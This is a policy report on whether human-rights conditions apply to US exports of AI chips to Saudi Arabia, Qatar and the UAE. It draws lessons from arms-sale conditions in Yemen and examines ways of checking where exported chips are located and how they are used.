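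AI chips bound for Saudi Arabia or Qatar need a license, so the general human-rights test can apply to them. The chip provisions are in a different section and contain no such test, so people often wrongly conclude that none exists. The extended test was still in the regulations in February 2026, according to CustomsMobile, a site that republishes them, and the July 2026 rule on the UAE did not amend it. When BIS approved chips for G42 and Humain in November 2025, its officials already had a legal reason to consider how the two buyers might use the chips against people.

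The test applies only to exports that need a license. Before November 2026, BIS required chip licenses for about 40 countries, and for companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries wherever they operated, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The November rule added five more countries. Chips sold almost anywhere else ship without a license.

### How much the test requires

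Officials could read "specifically" to cover any item that a particular buyer is likely to use for a particular abuse, which would include chips for a Saudi intelligence agency, or only goods whose main use is abusive, which would exclude all chips. BIS did not define the word in the 2020 rule. Its explanation favors the broader reading, because it mentions sensors and products for telecommunications and information security, which also have many ordinary uses.

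Even when officials find a human-rights risk, the regulation doesn't require them to refuse the application. The application only loses the favorable consideration generally given to applications without such a risk, which is weaker than a presumption of denial.

The 2020 change made the test easier to trigger in one way, because BIS no longer needs evidence of past violations, only a risk of future ones, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Human Rights Now Part of US Export Licensing Review*. According to Steptoe's *New Human Rights Licensing Policy Under US Export Controls*, officials can also consider abuses by companies and individuals, not just governments, which matters for a corporate buyer like G42.

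The old wording may have been stricter for Gulf governments, however. Under the old test, the killing of Jamal Khashoggi would have counted as evidence against the Saudi government in any sale of crime-control equipment to the kingdom. Under the new test, officials can accept all of that evidence and still approve a sale by arguing that this buyer will use these particular goods for something other than human-rights abuses, which is always plausible for a general-purpose chip.

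BIS's *Human Rights Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2023) tells exporters to include every fact relevant to human rights in an application and forbids them to "self-blind" by ignoring what they learn in the normal course of business. Officials then weigh the item, the country, the user, the intended use and the risk of diversion, along with any assurances or safeguards that would reduce the danger. BIS can therefore already put a human-rights condition into Humain's next chip license without new legislation. For example, it could accept a promise not to serve the security agencies, write the promise into the license, and treat a breach as a violation.

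Outsiders cannot easily tell whether BIS has ever refused chips on these grounds. The 2018 act generally keeps license applications confidential. It also exempts BIS from the statute people ordinarily use to challenge agency decisions in court, so a Saudi dissident could not use it to find out whether officials had considered the risk. The Commerce Department's public statements on the Humain and Qatar approvals do not mention a human-rights review. Officials may have done one privately, but nobody outside the government can check its reasoning.

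Congress has sometimes taken the decision away from officials. In November 2019 it directed the president to stop licensing crowd-control equipment for the Hong Kong police unless he first made certain certifications to Congress. Water cannons were on Congress's list but did not then need a license for Hong Kong, so BIS added them to its controls in October 2020, the same day it expanded the human-rights test. Such a law is much firmer than the general test because it names both the buyer and the goods. A law that barred exports of AI chips to named Gulf security agencies could work the same way, but it would not cover an agency that rented compute from someone else.

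### The criteria written for chips

The licensing policy for AI chips is in section 742.6, which covers goods that could upset regional stability. In the June 2026 text of eCFR's *Regional stability* (the eCFR is the government's online edition of its regulations), officials reviewing applications for firearms, military items and certain spacecraft must consider the American interest in promoting human rights around the world. The paragraphs on AI chips contain no such requirement. They sort applications by destination, the location of the buyer's headquarters, and how much computing power the country has already received. The policy for model weights, which was still in the regulations then, also lacked a human-rights criterion.

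In section 742.6, BIS included a specific human-rights instruction for military items but left it out for chips. The general human-rights test already covers both, so redundancy alone does not explain the omission.

In October 2024 BIS created a faster way for data centers abroad to get chips. Once approved as a "validated end user," an operator could receive them without a separate license for each shipment. The explanation of the program in the Federal Register (2024) mentions mass surveillance as one of the uses of advanced AI, with China as the example. The approval criteria in BIS's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)* concern export compliance, security and relationships with other companies, and do not include human rights. The closest requirement is that the operator be able to guard against "misuse" of its computing resources, but BIS did not define the term.

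The program would still have given officials useful information about repression. Approved operators had to allow inspections and submit reports twice a year that listed their customers and described how those customers were using their compute. BIS designed these reports to catch Chinese customers and diversion, but they would have shown a police agency on the customer list just as clearly. Crime-control items could not be exported under the program.

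The Biden administration went further in January 2025. In the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), officials warned that countries of concern were already using AI, including American-made AI, for abuses such as mass surveillance. Alongside the security conditions in the AI Diffusion Rule issued that day, BIS attached guidelines for validated data centers that contained two human-rights provisions:

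- **Admission:** an operator needed either a record of respecting human rights or a credible plan for doing so.
- **Use:** the operator had to ensure that nobody used the chips for activities that enabled human-rights abuses or the repression of democracy. BIS named censorship, arbitrary or unlawful surveillance, and abusive collection and analysis of genetic data.

BIS could also tell an operator not to serve a particular military or intelligence agency because of the risk of repression. The operator had to monitor its customers, keep records for five years and report any breach. If it did not comply, BIS could revoke its status or deny it further chips.

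This is the closest American rules have come to what the rights groups want, and by banning specific conduct it avoided having to judge a whole government. But the program relied on operators to police their own customers, a serious weakness in the Gulf, where G42's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. Had G42 joined, it would have had to report abuses by agencies under its own chairman's authority. An American operator such as Microsoft would have been better placed to refuse such a customer, though it too would have needed to know what the customer was doing.

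No one tested these provisions, because BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule. The guidelines were still in the code on August 26, 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*. The November 2026 rule then abolished both the Diffusion Rule and the whole data-center program, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. When BIS (2026) announced that rule, it said the aim was to protect national security and close a way around existing restrictions, and did not mention human rights.

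### What changed for the UAE in July 2026

BIS applies the general human-rights test only when it reviews a license application. When it dropped the chip license requirement for its approved buyers in the UAE, the test stopped applying to those exports, and BIS did not have to repeal section 742.7 or argue that human rights no longer mattered.

The exemption also covers American operators in the UAE. This is less troubling because Microsoft and Oracle can set terms for their customers, but those terms are private contracts that the companies can change.

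The rule also affects police equipment. According to the Federal Register text, Emirati agencies, including the police, can now use the Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) exception to receive goods controlled for reasons that include crime control without a license. The United States first wrote a human-rights test for crime-control goods. STA's own exclusions cover stun guns and restraints, and the general limits on license exceptions still apply. Some of the remaining equipment could be useful for surveillance. BIS gives thermal imaging cameras as an example of the security equipment that American data center companies in the UAE can now receive under STA, and Emirati agencies have the same full access to the exception.

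The final recipient and every end user must be on the approved list, and *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) advises exporters to check that they are. A ministry would need a license to hand its chips to an unlisted contractor, and the human-rights test would apply again. Renting out time on the chips is different because the chips stay where they are.

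The table shows how the rules in force in December 2026 apply to typical cases, assuming no other restriction, such as a sanction on the buyer.

| Transaction | License needed? | General human-rights test? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for Humain or for Qatar's QAI | Yes | Yes |
| Chips for MGX or an unlisted Emirati company | Yes | Yes |
| Chips for an Emirati ministry or police force | No | No |
| Chips for G42, or for Microsoft's data centers in the UAE | No | No |
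| Compute that G42 rents to the Emirati police | No | No |
| Large amounts of compute that G42 rents to a Chinese company | Yes | Yes |
| A Gulf ministry's use of a model hosted by an American company | No | No |

The "yes" for MGX may matter little, because BIS has said it intends to review MGX's applications favorably. The general test covers licenses required for almost any reason, so officials could consider human rights in deciding whether a Chinese company may rent G42's chips. Oddly, they could not do so when the customer is the Emirati state.

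G42's April 2027 deadline could bring human rights back into the decision. If the company has to apply to keep its status, officials will weigh American foreign policy interests, which, under BIS guidance, include promoting human rights. The Secretary of Commerce could therefore ask G42 for a ban on political surveillance without a change in the law, but he could also ignore the subject, because the published criteria do not mention it.

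### The end-use rules that survive

BIS kept the limits in Part 744 of the EAR for all the approved buyers. Part 744 restricts exports according to who will use them and for what, even when the item itself needs no license. Exporters still may not knowingly help an Emirati buyer make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and Part 744 also contains the November rule on remote access for Chinese companies. Some restrictions on missile work lapsed, so American suppliers no longer need a license under those provisions to support Emirati rockets and drones with a range of 300 kilometers or more.

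A government's spying on its critics does not trigger any of these rules. In July 2024, BIS proposed a rule that came closer, justified partly by the human-rights language of the 2018 act (BIS, 2024). It would have required licenses for many exports to police and other security services in countries under American arms embargoes. The Gulf monarchies are not under such embargoes, so the rule would not have covered their security agencies.

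The Entity List is the only tool in part 744 that BIS has used against repression. It names foreign organizations that need a license for some or all American goods. A listing would override the July exemption. If BIS listed an Emirati intelligence agency, the agency would again need a license for AI chips, which officials could refuse.

BIS has put police forces on its Entity List before. In October 2019 it listed the public security bureau of China's Xinjiang region and many of its branches over the repression of Uyghurs, along with companies that supplied surveillance technology, including Dahua, a camera maker with a joint venture in Saudi Arabia. In November 2021 it listed NSO Group, the maker of Pegasus, because governments had used its tools against journalists and activists.

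These listings are the clearest public record of the United States withholding technology on human-rights grounds. In China, BIS listed the police as well as their suppliers. In the Pegasus case it listed only the supplier, although several of the customers suspected of abusing the spyware were Gulf governments. A listing also depends on someone discovering the abuse. Journalists and researchers could find Pegasus on victims' phones, but a language model that reads intercepted messages inside a ministry's data center leaves no trace on their phones.

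### European and British tests

Article 5 of the European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation lets national authorities require a license for "cyber-surveillance" items that are not on the EU's control list, if the buyer may intend them for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter that learns of such a use through its own due diligence must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a license. American exporters of unlisted goods have no equivalent general duty.

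But the regulation defines cyber-surveillance items as those specially designed for covert surveillance of people through information and telecommunication systems. Phone-interception equipment easily fits this definition. In guidelines issued in 2024, the European Commission accepted that facial recognition software can sometimes fit it too. A general-purpose AI chip, such as Nvidia's, does not, because it is designed for many kinds of computation. The EU's test is therefore firmer than the United States' for finished surveillance systems, but weaker for the hardware they run on.

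For goods on the control list, national authorities assess human rights using their criteria for arms exports. These criteria could apply to chips that the EU lists. Another article allows individual member states to control unlisted goods on human-rights grounds, and a government could in principle use it for chips. The regulation also covers sending software and technology abroad electronically, but cloud access is harder to control because a foreign ministry that rents processing time receives neither the chip nor its design.

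Britain's licensing criteria are stricter than section 742.7 once they apply. The government says it will not grant a license if it finds a clear risk that the buyer might use the goods for internal repression, whereas an American official who finds a risk can still approve the sale. The British criteria cover licensed dual-use goods as well as weapons, so a controlled chip would fall under them. But like section 742.7, they don't apply when no license is required, as with ordinary remote use of a data center.

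The United States has also tried to coordinate these tests with other governments. In December 2021 it launched the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative with several partners, and in March 2023 more than 20 governments endorsed a voluntary code of conduct under it. They agreed to consider human rights when licensing technology that buyers could use to commit serious abuses. The code has no enforcement body, and none of the Gulf monarchies was among its first supporters. It covers only licensing decisions, so it does not apply to sales for which the exporting government has decided not to require a license.

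## What human-rights conditions on arms sales have achieved

Outsiders can't tell whether human-rights concerns have ever stopped an American AI chip from reaching a buyer, but they know a good deal about arms sales. The United States has had human-rights rules for arms sales since the 1970s, and Saudi Arabia and the UAE are among its biggest customers. Both countries went to war in Yemen in 2015, and American bombs killed civilians there.

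### What the rules require

The broadest American rule, section 502B of the Foreign Assistance Act, bars security assistance to a government with a "consistent pattern of gross violations" of human rights. Security assistance covers weapons sold as well as given, including commercial exports to a country's army, police or intelligence services. But the executive branch decides whether the pattern exists, and presidents have almost never formally made that finding about a country they wanted to arm. Even after such a finding, a president could continue the sales by certifying that extraordinary circumstances justified them.

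Congress can demand a report on a country's conduct and then vote to cut off assistance, or it can vote against a particular sale, but the president can veto either measure. In 2019 both houses voted to block weapons for Saudi Arabia and the UAE that the Trump administration had pushed through by declaring an emergency. Trump vetoed the resolutions, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes. According to a Quincy Institute brief, Congress had never blocked an arms sale by vote as of April 2025.

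The Leahy laws bar the State and Defense Departments from assisting an individual police or military unit if they have credible information that it has committed a gross violation such as torture or extrajudicial killing, unless its government is bringing the culprits to justice. These laws have more practical effect than section 502B because officials check units by name before training them. But they cover only US-funded aid, and the Gulf monarchies mostly buy their weapons with their own money.

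The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, forbids a government to export arms if it knows that the buyer would use them for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes (Article 6). For other sales, Article 7 requires the exporter to assess whether the arms could help the buyer commit serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law, consider ways to reduce the danger, and refuse if an "overriding risk" remains. Britain, France and Germany are parties. The United States signed in 2013 but never ratified, and Trump renounced the signature in 2019. The treaty covers conventional weapons, their ammunition and their parts, so it does not apply to AI chips.

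In February 2024 President Biden's National Security Memorandum 20 began requiring governments that bought American weapons to promise in writing not to use them to abuse human rights, as McBrien (2024) explained in *Biden Administration Issues New Arms Transfer Memorandum*. They also had to promise not to obstruct humanitarian aid, and the State Department had to report to Congress. The department's May 2024 report found that Israel might have broken humanitarian law in Gaza, but officials said the chaos of war kept them from identifying specific breaches, according to The Times of Israel's *Trump rips up Biden memo aimed at Israel on rights abuses*. The Trump administration revoked the memorandum in February 2025, shortly before it was due to issue its own report on Israel.

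### What American officials checked in Yemen

Saudi Arabia and the UAE began their campaign in Yemen to push back the Houthis, an Iran-backed rebel movement. Congress later asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the federal audit agency, how American support had affected civilians. GAO's *Yemen* (2022) put that support at $54.6 billion or more between fiscal years 2015 and 2021, most of it weapons and services the two countries bought. UN investigators had meanwhile documented dozens of coalition air strikes that killed or injured civilians, including hospital patients and wedding guests.

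American officials did investigate whether the buyers had passed weapons to others. In 2020 they looked into claims that the UAE had given American armored vehicles to its partners in Yemen without permission, and later told GAO that they had resolved the matter. They also investigated two American anti-tank missiles that Saudi Arabia had reportedly airdropped into Yemen and lost.

They did much less about how the buyers used the weapons they kept. Defense Department staff in the two countries had not filed a single report of possible misuse, and the State Department could not show GAO that it had investigated any. Officials said the monitoring program was never meant to track where or how a buyer used its weapons. Neither department had defined "misuse", and officials in both said that a strike that harmed civilians would not necessarily count. The American office that managed the largest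 number of Saudi purchases told GAO that it generally did not consider past use when preparing new sales.

WTOP (2022) reported that the State Department disputed GAO's overall conclusion and said it had given GAO evidence of oversight, but that GAO stood by its finding. The department agreed to write guidance for investigations, and in 2023 it set up a procedure for reviewing civilian harm caused with American weapons. According to The Washington Post, it had received nearly 500 reports about Israel's conduct in Gaza by October 2024, and none had led to action.

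The United States also tried to reduce the harm through training. US Air Force officials who ran seminars for Saudi officers saw clear progress by 2019. But a former State Department adviser to the Saudi military told GAO that much of the training covered strikes planned well in advance, while most of the coalition's civilian casualties came from strikes ordered at short notice. American officers had no access to the Saudi cell that ran the short-notice strikes.

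### The halt on offensive weapons for Saudi Arabia

Biden announced in February 2021 that the United States would end its support for offensive operations in Yemen, "including relevant arms sales". The State Department paused two munitions sales to Saudi Arabia. The administration also held up a license for 7,500 precision-guided bombs worth $478 million, according to *Biden reverses policy on weapons sales to Saudi Arabia* (Martin, 2024). The policy was partly a protest against the killing of Jamal Khashoggi.

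The halt covered less than its wording suggested. State Department officials told GAO that they had no specific definition of an offensive weapon. In November 2021 the department approved air-to-air missiles for Saudi Arabia that the White House described as defensive. The Saudis kept the bombs they had already bought, and American contractors kept maintaining their aircraft. The Quincy Institute's *The Yemen War in Numbers* used counts from the Yemen Data Project, a monitoring group, to show that coalition air raids stayed at about the same level from 2020 to 2021. In January 2022 the coalition carried out more than 400 raids, the heaviest sustained bombing in years.

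The same study found that raids dropped when American support seemed likely to end, as it did after Khashoggi's murder in October 2018, during the congressional fight of 2019 and after Biden's election. The Quincy Institute, which wanted all arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE to stop, read this pattern as proof of American influence. The timing is only suggestive evidence, since the UAE was also withdrawing most of its troops in 2019. But if the reading is right, the Saudis responded to the prospect of losing American support, then relaxed when the actual halt left most of that support in place.

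The bombing stopped with a UN-led truce in the spring of 2022. When Biden lifted the halt in August 2024, there had been no Saudi air strikes in Yemen since March 2022. A senior official said the Saudis "have met their end of the deal", Dawn (2024) reported. It is hard to say how much the halt contributed, because the coalition had its own reasons to stop. It was failing to defeat the Houthis, who were striking Saudi and Emirati territory.

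American priorities had also shifted after October 2023, as Washington wanted Saudi help over Gaza and against Iran. AFP's *US lifts restrictions on Saudi weapons, with eye on resolving Gaza* (2024) described rights concerns giving way to hopes for that help. Two months after the halt ended, the administration approved billions of dollars in new weapons for Saudi Arabia and the UAE, according to Fortune (2024). The official's explanation concerned the war and did not mention Khashoggi or the Saudis imprisoned for their writing.

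### The British court cases

In Britain, opponents of the war could take the government to court. Campaign Against Arms Trade, a pressure group, argued that ministers had broken their own licensing criteria, under which they must refuse a license if there is a clear risk that the buyer might use the arms in a serious violation of humanitarian law. The High Court rejected the claim in 2017. In June 2019 the Court of Appeal ruled that the government had acted unlawfully, because it had made no attempt to decide whether the coalition had broken humanitarian law in earlier strikes. The judges told ministers to answer that question and make the decision again, but did not forbid the sales.

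The government promised in the meantime not to grant new licenses for arms that Saudi Arabia might use in Yemen, although companies could keep exporting under existing licenses. In July 2020 ministers resumed licensing, saying they had found some possible violations but that these were isolated incidents rather than a pattern. The campaigners sued again, and in 2023 the High Court found the new decision lawful after hearing part of the evidence in secret.

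The litigation stopped new British arms licenses for Saudi Arabia for about a year. It also made the government assess how weapons had been used in the past before approving new sales, which American officials told GAO they had generally not done. Once ministers had made that assessment, the court left the conclusion to them. Campaigners in the United States could not easily bring the same case over chips, because Congress has shielded BIS from most such lawsuits.

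### The F-35 talks and the weapons in Sudan

The UAE has shown that it will sometimes reject American terms. After it recognized Israel in 2020, the Trump administration agreed to sell it F-35 stealth fighters, armed drones and munitions for $23 billion. Biden's officials reviewed the deal and then sought conditions, including limits on how the UAE could operate the jets. They were concerned about Chinese access to the technology and Huawei's role in Emirati phone networks. In December 2021 the UAE suspended the talks. An Emirati official cited technical requirements, restrictions on sovereign use of the aircraft, and cost. Earlier that month the UAE had ordered 80 Rafale fighters from France.

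These were security conditions, so the episode doesn't show how Abu Dhabi would respond to a demand about dissidents. It does show that a rich buyer can refuse conditions when it has an acceptable alternative. The UAE considered the Rafale good enough, though it is not a stealth aircraft. Langlois adds that American pressure over a suspected Chinese military site in the UAE did not stop the Emiratis from moving closer to Beijing, even after work on the site ended. But G42 later agreed to drop Huawei equipment to get American chips through Microsoft. The obvious difference is that no other country was selling chips as good as Nvidia's.

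The war in Sudan, where the army has been fighting the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF) since April 2023, is a test of Emirati promises. The United States has accused the RSF of genocide in Darfur, a region under a UN arms embargo. In January 2024 UN experts said there were credible allegations that the UAE was supplying the RSF through an airport in eastern Chad. Amnesty International later identified Emirati-made armored vehicles with French defensive systems in Sudan. It also identified Chinese guided bombs and howitzers there, and concluded that the UAE had almost certainly re-exported them. The UAE denies arming the RSF.

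In late 2024 Senator Chris Van Hollen was trying to block a $1.2 billion sale of rockets and missiles to the UAE. That December the Biden administration told him that the UAE had given assurances that it was not sending weapons to the RSF and would not do so. A month later he and Representative Sara Jacobs said that an administration briefing had confirmed that the UAE was sending weapons to the RSF. Most of the equipment that researchers identified was not American, so inspectors who checked only American weapons could have found all of them where they belonged.

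### Whether a bad record costs a country weapons

Individual cases can mislead, since the famous ones are known for what went wrong. Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *The organized hypocrisy of ethical foreign policy*, looked for a general pattern in major weapons exports from the United States, Britain, France and Germany to developing countries between 1992 and 2004. All four governments promised during those years to take human rights into account.

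The study used data from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute to examine separately whether a country received any weapons from a given exporter and, among the countries that did, what share of that exporter's weapons each one got. It rated human rights from 1 (political imprisonment and torture are rare) to 5 (they are widespread), and political systems from −10 (full autocracy) to 10 (full democracy). It also controlled for trade, alliances, distance, income, armed conflict and the buyer's military capacity.

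Neither a bad human-rights record nor autocracy made a country significantly less likely to receive weapons from the United States, Britain, France or Germany. Among countries that bought weapons, those with worse rights records got a larger share of American weapons, and more autocratic ones got a larger share of French and British weapons. Only Germany gave democracies a larger share, and that effect disappeared when the test only separated the most autocratic countries from the rest. Trade and alliances predicted sales better than human rights or democracy did.

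Earlier work by the political scientist Shannon Blanton, covering only the United States, had found that human-rights abusers were less likely to qualify for American arms, but that among countries that did qualify, their human-rights record did not affect the amount. Perkins and Neumayer point out that her data measured agreements, not deliveries, and that she did not control for alliances, trade or military capacity. They also suggest that her finding may reflect the inclusion of small arms in her data, since the US government may be more willing to refuse those. If so, human-rights rules may work best on goods with an obvious link to repression, which would make them less promising for chips.

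A later study by Indra de Soysa and Paul Midford compared American and Chinese arms transfers between 1989 and 2006. It found that China was no more inclined than the United States to arm autocrats and rights abusers. The academic blog Duck of Minerva grouped the study with research that mostly treats governments' human-rights promises in foreign policy as "organized hypocrisy".

These averages can't rule out that a condition changed a particular sale, and they don't measure whether buyers behaved better afterward. But they make it hard to argue that written commitments to human rights, by themselves, have changed where Western weapons go.

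### American policy now

The threshold for refusing a sale has changed under each recent president. Under Biden's 2023 policy, officials had to refuse if they thought it "more likely than not" that the buyer would use the weapons in serious violations of humanitarian or human-rights law. Trump rescinded that policy in March 2025. The White House gave no explanation, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Rescinds Biden's Arms Transfers Policy* (2025). In April he restored his 2018 policy, which forbids a transfer only if officials have "actual knowledge" that the buyer will misuse the weapons (Liang, *U.S. Reinstitutes 2018 Arms Trade Policy*, 2025). Officials must still consider the risk of human-rights abuses, but they can approve a sale despite it. Section 502B and the Leahy laws remain in force.

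The "actual knowledge" test is hard to meet when a government does not investigate. If nobody checks whether a buyer bombed a wedding with American weapons, officials will rarely know that the buyer is about to carry out a similar attack.

In February 2026 Trump issued an order adding an "America First Arms Transfer Strategy". It gives priority to buyers that have spent on their own defense, occupy important territory or contribute to American economic security, criteria that suit the Gulf monarchies well. *New Trump Strategy Promotes U.S. Arms Industry* (Abramson and Klare, 2026) points out that the order never mentions human rights, and that its new group for coordinating end-use monitoring seems meant mainly to prevent diversion. The order, *Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy* (Trump, 2026), also asks for a plan to reduce the "onerous" process by which American officials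 decide whether a buyer such as the UAE may transfer its weapons to a third party. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, sees the order as supplementing the 2018 policy and putting industrial goals ahead of foreign policy.

### What carries over to chips

Some of the governments that buy American arms also buy chips, and they pay for both with their own money. In Yemen, American officials looked for missing vehicles and missiles, and BIS likewise looks mainly for missing chips. Officials have also dropped restrictions when they needed the buyer's help, as they did with Saudi weapons in 2024 and Emirati chips in 2026.

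The halt on Saudi weapons depended on a distinction between offensive and defensive weapons that officials could not define. General-purpose chips cannot be divided this way, so a condition on their export would have to specify users or uses.

Weapons also leave evidence that outsiders can check. After a coalition strike killed scores of people on January 21, 2022, Amnesty International found that the bomb was the same American make as one that killed six civilians, including three children, in a Yemeni home in 2019. The Yemen Data Project could count raids month by month, so anyone could see when the Saudis had stopped. Outsiders cannot count how often a security agency searches its citizens' messages. If Washington wanted to copy the Saudi arrangement, it would do better to tie chip sales to something outsiders can see, such as the release of named prisoners, than to a promise about what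 happens inside a data center.

AI chips also have a shorter useful life than weapons. Saudi Arabia could keep bombing Yemen during the halt in arms sales because it had a stock of munitions and jets that last for decades. The halt lasted three and a half years, about the useful life of an AI chip. A halt of that length on new chips would leave a Gulf data center with mostly obsolete equipment, unless its owner found another supplier.

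## Whether anyone can check what exported computing power is used for

Officials can enforce a condition on exported chips only if they can find out when a buyer breaks it. To do that, they need to know where the chips are, who is using them and what the chips are computing. Location is the easiest to check and computation the hardest, but enforcing a ban on political surveillance depends mostly on checking the computation.

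### Where the chips are

The oldest way to check is to send a BIS officer to the building named on the license to compare the machines' serial numbers with the exporter's records. G42's first 35,000 chips would fill about 486 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, which one officer could check in about 40 hours at five minutes a rack.

An officer with less time could check a random sample. If a buyer had sent five of the 486 racks elsewhere and put look-alikes in their place, an officer who checked 50 racks would have a 42% chance of finding at least one fake, and one who checked 150 would have an 84% chance. The odds fall if the buyer knows when the officer is coming. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post on a bill now before Congress, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill's "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, though nuclear inspections can be.

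BIS would also need enough staff. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the agency would need ten more full-time employees to carry out the bill, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. They would write regulations, process licenses, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports for Congress. The estimate does not mention more inspectors abroad.

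BIS has also not always made clear which sales it was policing. When it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it left exporters unsure whether they still needed a license to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China. On May 31, 2026, it confirmed that they did, but let the buyers keep using the chips they already had. In its brief *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), the Washington think tank FDD could not say how many chips had gone to such buyers in the meantime.

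Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software offers a way to check a chip's location between visits. According to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*, a Vietnamese news report, Nvidia builds a digital certificate into each data-center processor at the factory. The customer installs a small program on its servers that collects readings such as power use, temperature and network delay. The program signs the readings with the certificate, so that Nvidia can tell which chip they came from, and sends them to Nvidia's servers.

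The network delay is what gives away the location, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, and each message has to go out and come back, so:

maximum distance in kilometers = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

A chip that responds to a server in Abu Dhabi within 20 milliseconds must be within 2,000 kilometers of it, which rules out China. The owner can delay the response to make the chip seem farther away but cannot make the signal travel faster, so a quick response is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, unless someone has copied the secret key inside it. Delays are weak evidence that a chip is far away, because network congestion also causes them. Iran would be harder to rule out than China, since Iran's coast is a couple of hundred kilometers from Abu Dhabi.

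Internet addresses are weaker evidence of where chips are. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips, which need a license for export to China, on monitoring pages whose addresses appeared to be Chinese. But traffic can pass through China while the hardware is elsewhere, and Lava said the finding did not establish a violation.

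### Nvidia's tracking requirement and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software began as an optional tool for data center managers. In early November 2026, Nvidia required it only for Southeast Asian cloud companies seeking official partner status, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On November 30, Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The software will let Nvidia confirm chips' identities and locations when BIS inspects a site, and Nvidia will also visit sites itself after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

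The software covers more than 100,000 chips, about a third of the number Washington has agreed to authorize for Qatar alone. Nvidia has not said what happens to a customer that refuses to install it. Jacobs points out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia also cannot use the software to switch a chip off. The requirement seems to cover G42's cloud subsidiary Core42 and Humain's cloud business, but not an Emirati ministry that buys chips for its own use.

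Congress is close to requiring some kind of location check. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). The Senate then put it in its version of the annual defense bill. On December 3 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval the act needed to go into the final bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). The act is not yet law, but Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

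Under the committee's text, the Commerce Department would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips. The mechanism would have to show whether someone had illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern". A draft in House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the department several options:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- certification by an American company that keeps secure control of the chips
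- location estimates based on signal delays
- any other method that the secretary finds can verify location with confidence

The draft did not direct the department to require a kill switch, or a mechanism that stops a chip from working outside an approved area. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

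The *Chip Security Act* (2025) would do little for Emirati dissidents. If an Emirati police force installed its chips where it said it would, they would pass every test the act lists. As introduced in the U.S. Congress, the bill also directed the Commerce Department to study "workload verification" (ways of checking what a chip is computing), but it did not make such checks a condition of sale.

### Who is using them

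Even a perfect count of exported chips would not show who is renting them or whose programs they are running. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, bought $4.6 billion of hardware, according to an investigation by the nonprofit C4ADS described in Tom's Hardware. American and Singaporean authorities have investigated the company for more than a year over suspected diversion to China, which Megaspeed denies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said his company had "counted every one" of the chips.

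Cloud operators check what their computing power is used for by screening customers, much as banks do. They verify each customer's identity and ultimate owner, and ask what the computing is for. They can then track how many chip-hours the customer uses and investigate when the total passes a set level, without looking at the customer's data. The main weakness, as Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, is that a customer can split its work among several providers that do not share information.

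BIS's November 2026 rule on Chinese customers turns this practice into a legal duty and requires exporters to keep records of a foreign data center's checks. Katten explains that if the data center will not supply the information, BIS presumes the exporter knows of a forbidden use. The rule also covers customers that train or supply models on behalf of a Chinese company, so using a simple front company does not avoid it.

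The rule also shows that BIS is willing to regulate what happens to a chip's computing power after delivery. The agency had previously advised that its regulations did not cover renting out computing capacity, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had pressed Congress for a law on the subject, apparently because it thought it needed one, so a court might still find that it has exceeded its authority. If the rule survives, BIS could write a similar one for computing power sold to named security agencies.

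Screening would work less well against those agencies than against Chinese companies, which an operator can refuse on nationality alone. An Emirati interior ministry could truthfully give its name and describe its purpose as "public safety", and the operator would have no reason under the current rule to refuse. If a license did bar the ministry, a state-owned contractor could rent the chips on its behalf. The operator would then have to ask whom the contractor served, and the contractor might be forbidden to answer.

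### What they are computing

A company that hosts its own model can often tell from customers' requests what they are using it for, as Anthropic did. A company that rents out bare chips has billing records showing the type of chip, the hours used, the power drawn and the network traffic, but normally not the customer's files. Nvidia's recent chips can also keep data encrypted while they process it, which protects customers from a prying operator but also hides what the chips are doing. Nvidia's location check relies on the same security features.

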